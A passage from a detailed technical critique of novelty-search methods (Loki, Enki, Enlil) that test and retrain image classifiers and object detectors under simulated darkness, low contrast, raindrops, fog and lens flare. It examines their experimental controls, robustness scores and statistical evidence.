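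The raindrop archive does not show how much the F-scores and the neuron activation pattern each influenced the search. A search guided by the F-scores would be expected to produce the archive's wide range of accuracy, but one guided by the pattern might too, because large central drops could also switch more neurons. Langford found no significant variation in neuron coverage between raindrops. Perhaps few neurons switched, in which case the F-scores would have had more influence, or similar numbers switched on and off. Repeating the search with the F-scores alone would show how much the pattern contributed.

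### Loki

Enki's approach comes from Loki, an earlier novelty-search tool from Michigan State University. Betty Cheng helped develop both. *Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, by Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues, introduced Loki and applied it to an autonomous vehicle system. Loki tests programs that monitor themselves and their surroundings and reconfigure themselves when conditions get worse.

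Ramirez (2013) gives a longer account in *Applying Evolutionary Computation Techniques to Address Environmental Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems*. He applied Loki to a simulated network of 15 to 30 data stores that copy messages to one another, so that a failure does not destroy the only copy. Each context sets the likelihood and severity of problems such as broken links, lost messages and false sensor readings. The behaviour vector records how well the network meets its requirements.

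| | Loki | Enki |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 | 10 |
| Generations | 15 | 50 |
| Contexts evaluated | 300 | about 500 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10, from archive and population | 3, from archive |
| Distance | Manhattan (sum of differences) | Euclidean |
| Behaviour | satisfaction of requirements | F-scores and neuron activity |

Loki also adds the most novel contexts in each generation to the archive. Ramirez describes these as the top 10% in one place and the top 20% in another.

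About 62% of the contexts in Loki's archive caused the network to violate a basic requirement for protecting data. In the others it met the requirement, though sometimes in undesirable ways. In some simulations, it reconfigured itself so often while trying to reconnect separated parts that copying the data took about 24 extra time steps. A search that rewarded only violations would not have favored these cases, but an engineer would probably want to know about them.

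Ramirez also compared Loki with random search, giving each 300 evaluations per trial. Random search found an average of 143 contexts that violated requirements, apparently more than Loki did, but most of them produced similar behaviour. This supports using novelty search to find different kinds of behaviour, but not to find as many failures as possible. Ramirez measured success by novelty scores, which favours Loki because its search is designed to increase them.

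### Conditions that developers can simulate

Enki can only explore conditions that the developer already knows how to simulate. Without a transformation function for snow, for example, it cannot test snow. Langford calls raindrops on the lens a "known unknown", because developers know what they look like but not how the network will respond. Enki can find harmful combinations of separately simulated conditions, such as a raindrop in a dark, low-contrast image, but only if the developer includes them all in the same search.

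Any faults in the simulation carry over into the archive. If the simulated drops bend light unrealistically, Enki may select contexts that affect the network only because of this error. Langford therefore suggests using the archive to guide further tests when the synthetic images are not realistic enough for retraining. Researchers could put real water drops on a lens, with the sizes and positions that Enki selected, and take photographs through it.

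## Testing networks with Enki's contexts

Langford tested Enki on two networks trained only on undisturbed photographs, to see whether its archives would expose weaknesses that other methods miss. For comparison, he tested each network on the original test photographs and on photographs altered either with random contexts or by DeepTest, which looks for images that activate new neurons.

### The networks and the conditions

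The CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers. It labels 91% of the undisturbed test photographs correctly. The KITTI detector is a RetinaNet, which uses a larger network of the same family, ResNet-50, to extract features from a photograph at several scales, and smaller networks to label the objects and draw boxes around them. Its recall on undisturbed photographs is 88%.

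The conditions were low brightness, low contrast, a raindrop on the lens, and all three together. The brightness transformation multiplies every pixel by a factor b, and the contrast transformation uses a factor c to pull every pixel towards a grey level m:

brightness: x′ = b · x

contrast: x′ = m + c · (x − m)

Both factors range from 0 to 1, where 1 leaves the photograph unchanged, so the experiment covers dim and washed-out pictures but not overexposed ones. If m is 125 and c is 0.1, pixel values of 50 and 200 become 117.5 and 132.5, which are hard to tell apart.

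The raindrops are relatively larger on CIFAR-10, where the largest covers about 25% of the picture, compared with about 10% on KITTI.

For each condition, Langford applied the archived contexts to the test photographs, which the search had never used. The contexts' effect is therefore not limited to pictures in the search sample.

### How much harder Enki's test sets were

Both networks performed worst on Enki's test sets under every condition. The table shows how many percentage points lower the accuracy or recall was on Enki's set than on the set it was compared with:

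| Condition | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against random | CIFAR-10 accuracy, against DeepTest | KITTI recall, against random | KITTI recall, against DeepTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 52.8 | 50.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Contrast | 48.4 | 44.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Raindrop | 17.9 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Combination | 37.9 | 37.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

These are averages over repeated trials. Langford tested the differences with paired t-tests, which compare the average difference with its variation from trial to trial. All 16 differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.01 or less, so a few lucky trials are unlikely to explain them.

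Random dimming is unlikely to raise the classifier's accuracy above 91%, so the gap for brightness implies that its accuracy on Enki's set was about 38% or lower. By the same reasoning, its accuracy was at most about 43% for contrast, 53% for the combination and 73% for raindrops.

The combination produced a smaller gap than brightness alone, probably because random combinations already do more damage. If a random brightness value and a random contrast value each have a 20% chance of being harmful, 36% of random pairs contain at least one harmful value. This makes the random test set harder and leaves less room for Enki's set to be harder still.

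For the same reason, the smaller gaps on KITTI do not show that the detector works better in bad conditions. The two measures also differ, because recall counts only missed objects and would not change if a raindrop made the detector report a car that wasn't there.

Any search for varied behaviour should produce some gap. For example, a hypothetical classifier might score 10% in complete darkness, with its accuracy rising in a straight line to 90% at a brightness of 0.2 and staying there above that. Random brightness values between 0 and 1 would give an average accuracy of 82%, because four out of five do no harm. An archive with accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 90% would average 50%. The 32-point gap appears because the archive contains few of the harmless settings that make up most of the random set.

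### Why coverage is a poor guide in the dark

Langford also plotted each context's neuron coverage against the network's accuracy or recall. The two tended to rise together for brightness and contrast, with a correlation above 0.5, and were also strongly correlated for the combined conditions. For raindrops, coverage hardly varied between contexts and had no strong correlation with performance, probably because a drop alters only a small part of the image.

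Darkness lowers coverage because it weakens the signals inside the network. Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2 on a clear photograph and its bias is −0.5. Its output is 1.5, so it counts as active. At a brightness of 0.2, the inputs add up to only 0.4. Adding the bias gives −0.1, which the activation function turns into zero, so the neuron is no longer active.

This is a problem for any search that maximises coverage, because if the hardest pictures activate the fewest neurons, the search will favour easier ones. With raindrops, coverage gives the search almost no guidance.

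The results for DeepTest only partly fit this explanation. DeepTest can be roughly compared with random contexts by subtracting one column of the table from another. On KITTI, DeepTest's brightness and contrast sets were about 3 and 5 points easier than the random ones, which fits the explanation, but on CIFAR-10 they were about 2 and 4 points harder.

DeepTest rewards images for activating *new* neurons rather than many neurons. A neuron with negative weights can become active when the picture darkens, so a dark picture can add to DeepTest's total even though it activates fewer neurons. Langford gives few details of how he adapted DeepTest to these conditions, so it is difficult to explain why results on the two datasets disagree.

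On the same plots, most random contexts cluster at high coverage and high performance, while Enki's are more evenly spread. This confirms that the search works as designed. But Enki selects contexts partly for differences in F-scores and neuron coverage, so their spread is not independent evidence that they expose more kinds of fault.

### Pictures that nobody could classify

The permitted ranges include settings that make every image invalid. A brightness of 0 turns a photograph black, and a contrast of 0 turns it plain grey. Settings just above 0 are hardly better. At a brightness of 0.01, no pixel can exceed 3 out of 255, so the picture would look black on an ordinary screen.

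The low accuracy on Enki's brightness set could therefore come partly from pictures that no person could recognise. If an archive's accuracies were spread evenly between 10% and 91%, they would average about 50%. Enki's averaged 38% at most, so its archive must have contained more very harmful contexts than an even spread would.

Novelty search should keep out most duplicates of a black image, but it may not limit *nearly* black ones. Two settings can both reduce the classifier to chance accuracy and still activate different neurons. If Enki weights each neuron as heavily as an F-score, it may treat the two settings as very different and keep both.

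Suppose the archive's 50 brightness contexts averaged 38%, and 20 of them were so dark that the classifier scored 10%. The other 30 would then average about 57%, which is still far below 91% but well above the full archive's average. Unreadable images would explain the whole drop only if about 33 of the 50 contexts produced them and the other 17 left accuracy at 91%, which seems unlikely. Listing the archived brightness values beside their accuracies would show how much of the drop comes from unreadable images.

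An earlier experiment with Enki raises the same doubt. *X-PLORE* (2020), a US Air Force Research Laboratory project report by Cheng and Philip McKinley, describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell from 91% to 10% under conditions that Enki had selected, such as low light, haze and rain. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so a program that always gave the same answer would also score 10%.

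A network would score 10% on black pictures. It could also score 10% by giving the same answer to every dim picture, including those a person could still recognise, which would be a real fault. Cheng and McKinley do not give the settings that led to this score, or say whether it is the average for the archive or the result for its worst context.

The raindrop results are less open to this objection because even the largest drop leaves about three-quarters of a CIFAR-10 picture uncovered. A drop can still hide the part of the object that a person would need to see, and on KITTI it can cover a distant car completely. Langford recommends excluding training images in which the drop hides the object but does not describe a similar check for the test images, so some of the missed objects on KITTI may have been impossible to see.

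*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard for a vision system's reliability. A developer could use this standard to limit Enki's search by showing people photographs at several brightness levels and finding the level at which they start to mislabel them. Enki would then search only brighter settings, so any failure it found could be attributed to the network.

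### A varied test set is not a failure rate

Even if every image were valid, a 38% score on Enki's brightness set would not mean that the classifier fails on 62% of dim pictures. The proportion of errors in actual use depends on how often each context occurs:

expected error rate = Σ p(g) · e(g)

Here p(g) is the share of pictures taken in context g, and e(g) is the network's error rate in that context. Averaging over Enki's archive gives each of the 50 contexts a weight of 1/50, however rare it is.

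Imagine a camera in the rain with three kinds of drop on its lens:

| Drop | Share of pictures | Accuracy | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, near the edge | 97% | 90% | 9.7 points |
| Medium | 2% | 60% | 0.8 points |
| Large, in the centre | 1% | 20% | 0.8 points |

The expected error rate is 11.3%, but an archive with equal numbers of each kind would suggest 43%. Most errors in use come from the mild drops because they are so common, whereas a test set selected for variety emphasizes the rare, severe ones.

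Langford presents this disregard for likelihood as an advantage because the assessment does not favour the conditions a developer expects, which makes sense when looking for weaknesses. Rare contexts can also matter out of proportion to their share of the errors. A large drop may stay on the lens for several seconds, and a car that misses the same pedestrian in frame after frame is in more danger than one that makes as many mistakes at scattered moments.

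The random test set does not estimate failures in use either, because every value in the permitted range is equally likely to be drawn, while real light levels are not equally common. Its average also depends on the limits the developer sets. The invented classifier described above averages 82% over brightness values from 0 to 1, 70% over values from 0 to 0.4, and 90% if the range starts at 0.2. To estimate a real failure rate, developers would need to know how often their cameras encounter each light level or drop size.

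### The missing control

Enki chooses its 50 contexts from about 500 that it has tried on the network. Langford does not report how many random contexts he drew or how many evaluations he allowed for them, so the two methods may not have had equal budgets.

Enki's advantage could come from breeding new contexts from earlier ones, from discarding those that resemble the rest, or from both. The random baseline does neither, so the comparison cannot show whether the breeding is necessary. Using more random contexts would not have answered this question. Most of the additional ones would be harmless too, so the average accuracy over 500 should be about the same as over 50.

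A fairer control would keep the selection and leave out the evolution:

1. Draw 500 contexts at random from the same ranges.
2. Apply each one to a sample of training photographs and record the behaviour vector, as Enki does.
3. Compute every context's novelty score, remove the lowest-scoring context, and repeat until 50 remain.
4. Apply these 50 to the test photographs and compare the results with those for Enki's archive.

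This takes as many network evaluations as Enki. The selection adds little computation, since 500 contexts form 124,750 pairs and each pair's distance needs calculating only once.

If such a control were run on the invented classifier, about 100 of 500 random brightness values would fall below 0.2. The classifier's accuracies at those values would be spread between 10% and 90%, less than one point apart on average. Keeping the 50 most different contexts would give an average accuracy of about 50%, compared with 82% without selection, which would reproduce the 32-point gap without crossover or mutation.

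For brightness alone, the control might do better than Enki. Nearly all of its 500 draws would be different, while Enki probably tries only about 70 distinct brightness values because crossover cannot create new ones. The 52.8-point gap is the largest in the experiment, but it comes from a condition where evolution can add little.

Evolutionary search has more room to improve on random sampling when several conditions interact. The combination has six parameters, and dividing the range of each into five parts gives 15,625 possible settings, of which 500 random draws can reach only about 3%. Breeding from a context that produces unusual behaviour is a sensible way to find others if such contexts are rare and close together, but random draws will find plenty if harmful contexts are common. We can't tell from the 37.9-point gap on CIFAR-10 which of these is the case.

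Another control, like one Lehman and Stanley used in their maze experiments, would be a version of Enki that keeps its mutation, crossover and archive but picks parents at random. If this version's archive were as varied as the original's, the tournament would not be adding variety.

### Using the archive

A developer can still learn a lot from an Enki archive, especially about where performance starts to fall. The invented classifier's accuracy changes only at brightness values below 0.2. Only about 10 of 50 random brightness values would fall in that range, but an archive with evenly spaced accuracies would have nearly all its contexts there. A developer who needs an accuracy of at least 80% could use the archive to place the limit at a brightness of about 0.175, with several contexts on either side of it. This would help the developer decide when a car should slow down or rely on another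 sensor.

The archive is also small enough to inspect by eye. A developer could apply all 50 contexts to one photograph, sort the results by accuracy, and discard any that a person could not recognise. If the network fails on some of the clearer pictures, the developer has found a weakness worth investigating. The developer can then use the F-scores for each class to check whether the weakness affects every kind of object or only some, such as cats and dogs.

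Developers can also use patterns in the archive to design further tests. To follow up Langford's finding about large central drops, a developer could fix a drop's position and increase its radius one pixel at a time, which takes only ten evaluations on CIFAR-10.

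## Retraining with Enki's contexts

A developer who knows which raindrops or light levels confuse a network can add images with those conditions to its training data. Langford used Enki's archives to retrain the CIFAR-10 classifier and the KITTI detector. He compared the retrained networks with the originals and with networks retrained on random contexts, but he did not retrain any on DeepTest's images.

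### The retraining loop

The retrained network has the same layers as the original but starts from fresh weights. An epoch is one pass through the training images. At the start of each epoch, the program prepares the images as follows:

1. For each clear photograph, it draws a random number that decides whether to disturb the photograph. On average it disturbs half of them.
2. For each photograph it disturbs, it picks a context at random from the archive and applies it with the transformation function.
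3. It gives the disturbed image the label of the original photograph.

The optimiser then adjusts the weights using this mixture of clear and disturbed images. The next epoch starts with new draws, so a photograph may be clear in one epoch and have a large drop across it in the next.

A setting called ρ controls how many images are disturbed and how many are left clear. Langford's text defines ρ as the share to disturb, but his pseudocode disturbs an image when a random number is greater than ρ, which would make ρ the share to leave clear. Both definitions give the same result at 0.5, the value Langford used, but anyone trying other values would have to choose between them.

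The original KITTI detector trained for 25 epochs on 6,373 photographs. If retraining also runs for 25 epochs, the program makes about 80,000 disturbed images, but each photograph appears in only about 11 of the archive's 50 contexts. The network has to learn about the other contexts from other photographs.

### The robustness score

To measure the benefit of retraining, Langford used a score for how little a disturbance changes the network's output. It comes from Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, and relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same classes:

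KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the probability the network assigns to class i for the clear photograph, and Q(i) is the probability it assigns for the disturbed one. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

A two-class classifier might give a clear photograph a 90% probability of being a deer and 10% of being a horse. A small drop changes these to 60% and 40%, and the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4), or about 0.23. A larger drop reverses them to 10% and 90%, and the divergence is 1.76.

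The robustness score of a photograph x is one divided by the largest divergence over all the contexts g:

ψ(x) = 1 / max KL(P(x), P(T(g, x)))

With only these two drops, the deer photograph scores 1 / 1.76, or 0.57. The network's score is the mean over all the test photographs.

Yu and colleagues designed the score for adversarial examples, and it worked well for them. They tested three versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with scores of 68, 78 and 163. Under one strong attack, these networks labelled 0%, 19% and 44% of the images correctly. The score was also low for a defence that only seemed to work. A network with this defence labelled 72% of images correctly under one attack but none under another. Its score was 60.5, close to the 58.3 of a network with no defence.

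However, the attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel by no more than 8 out of 255, which a person would hardly notice, so a good network should give almost the same output. Enki's contexts can turn a photograph black, and a good network should then become much less certain.

### Problems with the score

Averaging the scores gives the least disturbed photographs far too much weight. If the largest divergences for three photographs are 0.01, 1 and 2, their scores are 100, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 33.8. Raising the first divergence from 0.01 to 0.02 barely changes the network's output but cuts the mean to 17.2, while halving the third from 2 to 1, a real improvement, raises the mean only to 34. If no context changes the output for a photograph, the formula divides by zero. Averaging the divergences before inverting them would largely remove the problem.

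The score also does not use the correct label. For example, two CIFAR-10 classifiers could both label every clear photograph correctly with complete certainty, and the archive's only context could be total darkness. Given a black picture, classifier A might assign 10% to each of the ten classes, while classifier B assigns 99% to bird.

| | Score for birds | Score for other classes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
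| Classifier A | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Classifier B | about 100 | 0.15 | about 10 |

B scores more than 20 times as high as A, although A's output is the sensible one. Nearly all of B's score comes from the tenth of the photographs that show birds, which B happens to get right.

A network's score can also rise if the network becomes less confident. Multiplying the raw outputs of its last layer by a positive constant changes the probabilities but not which class is most probable. Yu and colleagues found that multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 100 lowered one network's score from 0.96 to 0.012, and dividing them by 100 raised it to about 1,678. They solved this by rescaling the outputs before computing the probabilities, which kept the same network's score between 57.9 and 59.5. Langford gives their formula but does not mention the rescaling. If he did not rescale, some of the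 improvement after retraining could come from lower confidence, since a network that trains on many hard pictures may well become less confident.

Adding contexts can lower a network's score but never raise it, because the score depends only on the largest divergence. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same contexts. A network that fails in one context out of 50 can score the same as one that fails in all 50.

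A measure based on errors would avoid some of these problems. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes one that gives a probable upper limit on a network's mean squared error when random noise alters its inputs. A simpler measure for Enki's classifier would be the share of photographs it labels correctly in every context.

### Results on CIFAR-10

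Retraining with Enki's contexts raised the classifier's robustness score under all four conditions. The first two columns of numbers are Langford's average differences, and the others follow by subtraction and division:

| Condition | Enki retraining minus original | Enki retraining minus random retraining | Random retraining minus original | Random retraining's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
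| Brightness | 4.70 | 0.96 | 3.74 | 80% |
| Contrast | 4.99 | 1.68 | 3.31 | 66% |
| Raindrop | 2.93 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 68% |
| Combination | 2.67 | 0.45 | 2.22 | 83% |

All eight differences in the first two columns are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). The subtraction is valid only if both comparisons used the same Enki-retrained networks. If they did, random contexts produced between two thirds and just over four fifths of the improvement without any search.

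This is plausible because a random set usually contains some harmful contexts. If 10 of 50 random brightness values are harmful, as with the invented classifier, one training image in ten is difficult, and that may be enough for the network to learn most of what it needs. Enki's archive contains a higher proportion of difficult settings, which could account for the rest of the gain.

It is hard to judge whether the additional gain matters in practice. The results tables give only differences in the score, so a gain of 0.96 might be large or small relative to the score itself. Langford reports that both kinds of retraining made the classifier more accurate on synthetic images, but he shows the amounts only in bar charts. Those charts also cover undisturbed photographs, though he does not discuss whether retraining made the network worse at labelling them.

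### Results on KITTI

The results for the detector are less consistent:

| Condition | Enki retraining minus original | Enki retraining minus random retraining | Random retraining minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.42 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Contrast | 2.59 | 0.65 | 1.94 |
| Raindrop | 1.19 | 2.38 | −1.19 |
| Combination | 5.76 | 1.51 | 4.25 |

The raindrop row implies that retraining with random contexts did worse than no retraining. This contradicts Langford's text, in which the original networks were the least robust and random contexts improved them. Objects hidden by raindrops are unlikely to explain the worse result. Training on a labelled car that a drop completely covers could harm the network, but Enki's large central drops should hide cars more often than random ones do.

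The two comparisons may have used different trials, which would make the subtraction invalid. One of the figures could also be a misprint. The second figure, 2.38, is exactly twice 1.19, though that may be a coincidence.

The score is also harder to interpret for a detector. A classifier gives one set of probabilities per photograph, but a detector gives a set for each box it draws, and a raindrop can change the number of boxes. Langford does not explain how he matched the boxes or combined their divergences. The score may also stay the same when a box moves away from its object but keeps its label.

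### How many trials there were

Training and searching both involve chance, so the results vary from one trial to the next. Langford states that he ran at least ten independent trials of each experiment, but most of his printed results imply fewer. In a paired t-test,

t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of pairs. Rearranging this gives

n = (t × standard deviation / mean difference)²

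For the KITTI detector with raindrops, the comparison of Enki and random retraining has a mean difference of 2.38, a standard deviation of 0.33 and a t of 10.18. This gives n = (10.18 × 0.33 / 2.38)², or 1.99. The same calculation for all the comparisons gives:

| Experiment | Number of trials implied |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test sets | 9 or 10 |
| KITTI, test sets | 4 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10, retraining | 5 to 7 |
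| KITTI, retraining | 2 or 3, but 5 for contrast against the original network |

These numbers are calculated from rounded figures, but the rounding is too small to explain the gap. In the raindrop example, the exact result would still be between about 1.9 and 2.1.

The printed p-values also fit two trials better than ten. For the comparison between Enki retraining and the original detector under raindrops, the paper reports a t of 7.02 and a p-value of 0.05. A one-sided test with that t would give a p-value of 0.045 with two trials and below 0.0001 with ten.

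Training a detector takes much more computing than testing one, which might explain why there were fewer trials of retraining. Two trials are weak evidence. The two raindrop differences must have been about 2.1 and 2.6. If Enki and random contexts were equally good for retraining, both trials would still favour Enki one time in four. The t-test can give a lower p-value only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed, which can't be checked with two numbers.

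For the combined conditions, the reported p-value for Enki's advantage over random retraining is 0.05. With two trials, the unrounded value is about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence that Enki's contexts raise the score more than random ones do, because they come from more trials and the differences are large relative to the standard deviations.

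### Overfitting to the archive

A network overfits when it learns details of its training data that do not apply elsewhere. Here, it could learn to cope with the 50 archived contexts and still fail in others. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples to become more robust could similarly overfit to those examples.

Langford's procedure tests the retrained network on new photographs but with the same archived contexts used in retraining. This makes the comparison with random retraining uneven, because only the network retrained with Enki's contexts has trained on the test contexts.

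Langford's plots also cover test sets made with random contexts and with DeepTest, and the networks retrained with Enki were the most robust on average over all the sets. This makes it less likely that they had only learned the contexts in the archive. However, they could still have done poorly on one of the sets, and Langford does not specify which sets the differences in his tables come from.

The risk probably depends on the condition. Fifty brightness values between 0 and 1 can cover the range closely, so a new value will usually be near one the network has trained on. The combination has six parameters, so 50 contexts leave most of its space empty.

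Langford suggests fuzzing, or changing each context slightly every time the program applies it. A drop at (0.50, 0.50) might appear at (0.48, 0.53) in one epoch and (0.51, 0.46) in another. He left fuzzing out of the experiments to compare the exact contexts Enki had selected.

Retraining with random contexts could use even more variety by drawing a new context for every disturbed image. Over 25 epochs on KITTI, that would give about 80,000 contexts with almost no extra computation. Langford does not state how many random contexts he used for retraining, so his comparison may not show how well random sampling can do.

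Another option is to search again after retraining, because the new network may have different weaknesses. Langford describes a repeatable cycle like this for his model vehicle's throttle controller. He first tuned the controller on one pattern of target speeds, which cut its mean squared error on that pattern from 0.528 to 0.018. He then used Enki to search for patterns that produced varied behaviour, and tuned the controller again on those. He did not report a second round for the image networks. Later tools put the search inside the training loop.

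### Retrained detectors on a small rover

A test on a small rover gives results that are easier to interpret. Langford trained its detector on 2,000 photographs of people and deer in a controlled area, and it reached an F-score of 96.8% on 500 others. He then applied random changes to the images and retrained a separate detector with Enki for each condition:

| Condition | Original detector's F-score | Retrained detector's F-score |
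|---|---|---|
| Hue, saturation and lightness | 2% | 60.7% |
| Raindrops | 5% | 87% |

Unlike the robustness score, the F-score depends on the correct labels. The test contexts were also random, not drawn from Enki's archive, so the improvement extends to contexts not used for training. But no detector was retrained on random contexts for comparison, and on CIFAR-10 such retraining produced most of the gain.

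The rover uses its original detector in clear conditions and switches to a retrained one when conditions become too difficult for the original. This protects its performance on clear images from any side effects of retraining, but the rover must recognise when to switch.

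## Enlil and the prediction of failure

A rover that carries several detectors has to recognise, from its camera images alone, when the ordinary detector is likely to fail. Langford and Cheng developed Enlil for this purpose, and Langford describes it in a chapter of his dissertation. Enlil trains a second network, a behaviour oracle, to predict from each image how well the detector will perform. It uses novelty search to supply the oracle with equal numbers of training examples from harmless and harmful conditions.

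### Varied contexts with the same effect

Enki treats two small raindrops in opposite corners as near-duplicates if they have the same effect on the network. An oracle trained on only one of them may learn that only that corner is safe. Enlil therefore includes the context's settings in the behaviour vector, along with measures such as the detector's recall.

Enlil also divides behaviour into categories and builds a separate archive for each. Each search follows Enki's cycle, except that after running the detector, Enlil discards every context outside the target category, so none of these can enter the archive or become a parent. The remaining contexts all have similar effects, so their novelty scores depend mainly on how different they look.

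Langford tested Enlil on object detectors for KITTI and for the Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of road photographs taken from a car. He used three categories, based on how much a context lowers recall over a set of validation images:

- General failure: recall for all objects falls by more than 5%.
- Pedestrian failure: recall for all objects falls by 5% or less, but recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%.
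- No failure: every other context.

The pedestrian threshold is very sensitive. On undisturbed KITTI photographs, the detector finds 70% of pedestrians and cyclists. If the validation images contained 1,000 of them, missing 11 of the 700 it normally finds would count as a pedestrian failure, and a different selection of photographs could easily change the result.

The categories, like Enki's scores, describe a context's average effect, so a drop that hides the only pedestrian in one photograph may still count as "no failure". The oracle learns to predict this average, but a car needs a prediction of whether the detector has missed something in the car's latest image.

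### How many contexts each method has to try

Langford simulated fog (two parameters), lens flare (seven), a raindrop on the lens (four) and falling rain (four). He built archives of 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts and compared Enlil with random sampling. The table shows how many contexts each method has to try to find 400 general failures, 400 pedestrian failures and 400 harmless contexts. The mix is the ratio of these three categories, in that order, among random draws, and the totals for random sampling are projections from that ratio.

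| Condition | Random mix | Enlil | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 19:1:6 | 1,691 | 15,285 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 1:1:13 | 1,431 | 6,286 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 1:1:4 | 1,428 | 2,712 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 19:1:1 | 1,581 | 8,581 |
| Waymo, fog | 6:2:1 | 1,437 | 3,650 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 1:8:50 | 1,409 | 24,233 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 1:3:16 | 1,421 | 8,103 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 9:1:1 | 1,473 | 4,362 |

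The random total depends on the rarest category:

draws needed ≈ contexts needed per category / share of the rarest category

On Waymo, about one random lens flare in 59 causes a general failure, so finding 400 takes about 400 × 59 = 23,600 draws. For the smallest fog archive on Waymo, the mix is 4:2:1. One draw in seven belongs to the rarest category, and 100 of those take about 700 draws. Langford's projection is 711, compared with 528 for Enlil, so the search saves little. (The formula fits all the projections reasonably well except those for KITTI fog, where the printed mix implies about 10,400 draws, not 15,285.)

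The number of contexts Enlil tries hardly depends on the mix of categories. Across all 24 combinations of dataset, condition and archive size, it tried between 138 and 491 more contexts than it kept. Once it has found a few members of a rare category, breeding from them apparently produces many more.

This efficiency may reduce variety. Enlil kept 85% of the Waymo lens flares it tried, while Enki keeps about 10% of its contexts, so Enlil had little opportunity to reject similar flares. The 400 harmful flares could all descend from a few early ones. Langford's tables show how balanced the archives are, but not how varied the contexts are within each category.

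Generating contexts with Enlil took about an hour longer per trial than random sampling on a single workstation. If the baseline was testing the same number of random contexts without balancing them, Enlil is clearly faster than balancing by random sampling for Waymo lens flares. Random sampling would need about 23,000 extra evaluations to balance those contexts. To finish them in an hour, the workstation would have to complete more than six a second, and each evaluation runs the detector on a whole set of images. For the 300 fog contexts, random sampling needs only 411 extra evaluations, so it would be faster than Enlil if each took less than about nine seconds.

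### From an image to a prediction

The behaviour oracle has four parts. The first separates the disturbance from the rest of the image, and the second reduces it to a set of features. The third uses these features to estimate the context, such as a raindrop's position, radius and blur. The fourth predicts the category from that estimate.

Enlil trains the oracle on photographs disturbed with the archived contexts. It first trains the fourth part alone to predict the category, then freezes that part and trains the whole network to estimate the context's settings. The category labels therefore do not directly influence the features the oracle extracts. A developer can also check the estimate, for example to see whether the oracle has put the drop in the right place.

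The disadvantage is that the category depends only on the estimated context, so two identical drops should lead to the same prediction even if one covers a pedestrian and the other covers empty road.

Images that no person could recognise are less of a problem for predicting a network's failures than for testing its robustness. Langford allows raindrops with a radius of up to a third of the image's width, so a drop in the middle of a KITTI photograph can cover its full height. The car needs a warning when the detector cannot see through such a drop, even though this is not a flaw in the detector.

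### How accurate the oracles are

Langford tested the oracles on separate photographs disturbed with random contexts. The table shows the percentage of each category that the oracles recognised after training on 1,200 contexts. In each cell, the first figure is for the oracle trained with Enlil and the second is for the one trained on random contexts. The means give the three categories equal weight.

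| Condition | General failure | Pedestrian failure | No failure | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5 / 96.9 | 90.1 / 0.0 | 76.4 / 93.2 | 88.3 / 63.4 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0 / 75.0 | 75.3 / 40.2 | 84.5 / 94.8 | 81.6 / 70.0 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 89.3 / 93.2 | 79.2 / 60.1 | 88.3 / 79.7 | 85.6 / 77.5 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 89.7 / 96.6 | 73.3 / 4.7 | 27.3 / 71.5 | 63.4 / 57.6 |
| Waymo, fog | 97.8 / 98.0 | 81.1 / 88.2 | 76.4 / 53.3 | 85.1 / 79.8 |
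| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4 / 51.2 | 40.3 / 3.8 | 80.3 / 99.2 | 67.0 / 51.4 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 77.0 / 56.1 | 52.8 / 37.1 | 88.4 / 96.7 | 72.8 / 63.3 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 82.1 / 97.7 | 60.7 / 12.7 | 36.0 / 37.9 | 59.6 / 49.4 |

Enlil's oracles had the higher mean in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Much of the advantage comes from categories that are rare in random samples. On KITTI fog, the oracle trained on random contexts predicted none of the pedestrian failures. With 300 random raindrops on Waymo, the oracle predicted "no failure" almost every time, which gives a mean of 33.3%.

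Enlil's oracles trained on 300 contexts beat the random oracles trained on 600 under all eight conditions. Enlil tries more contexts than it keeps, but in seven of the conditions it had still tried fewer than 600, so the extra trials do not explain its advantage. This comparison is better than those for Enki, where the random method's budget is unknown.

Enlil's oracle handles rain poorly. On KITTI, it recognised only about a quarter of the harmless rain at every archive size, so the other three quarters would set off false alarms. Quadrupling the archive raised the mean only from 63.1% to 63.4%, so a shortage of contexts is probably not the cause.

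The oracle may be unable to distinguish pedestrian failures from harmless rain. If it predicted "pedestrian failure" for 73% of the images in each group, it would score 73% on pedestrian failures and 27% on harmless rain, which is almost exactly what Langford reports. The sensitive 1% threshold could contribute by making the labels unreliable. One of the four rainfall settings is also a random seed, which presumably determines where the streaks fall. Neighbouring seeds would produce unrelated patterns, so the oracle would have difficulty estimating the seed from an image.

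### Rare failures and false alarms

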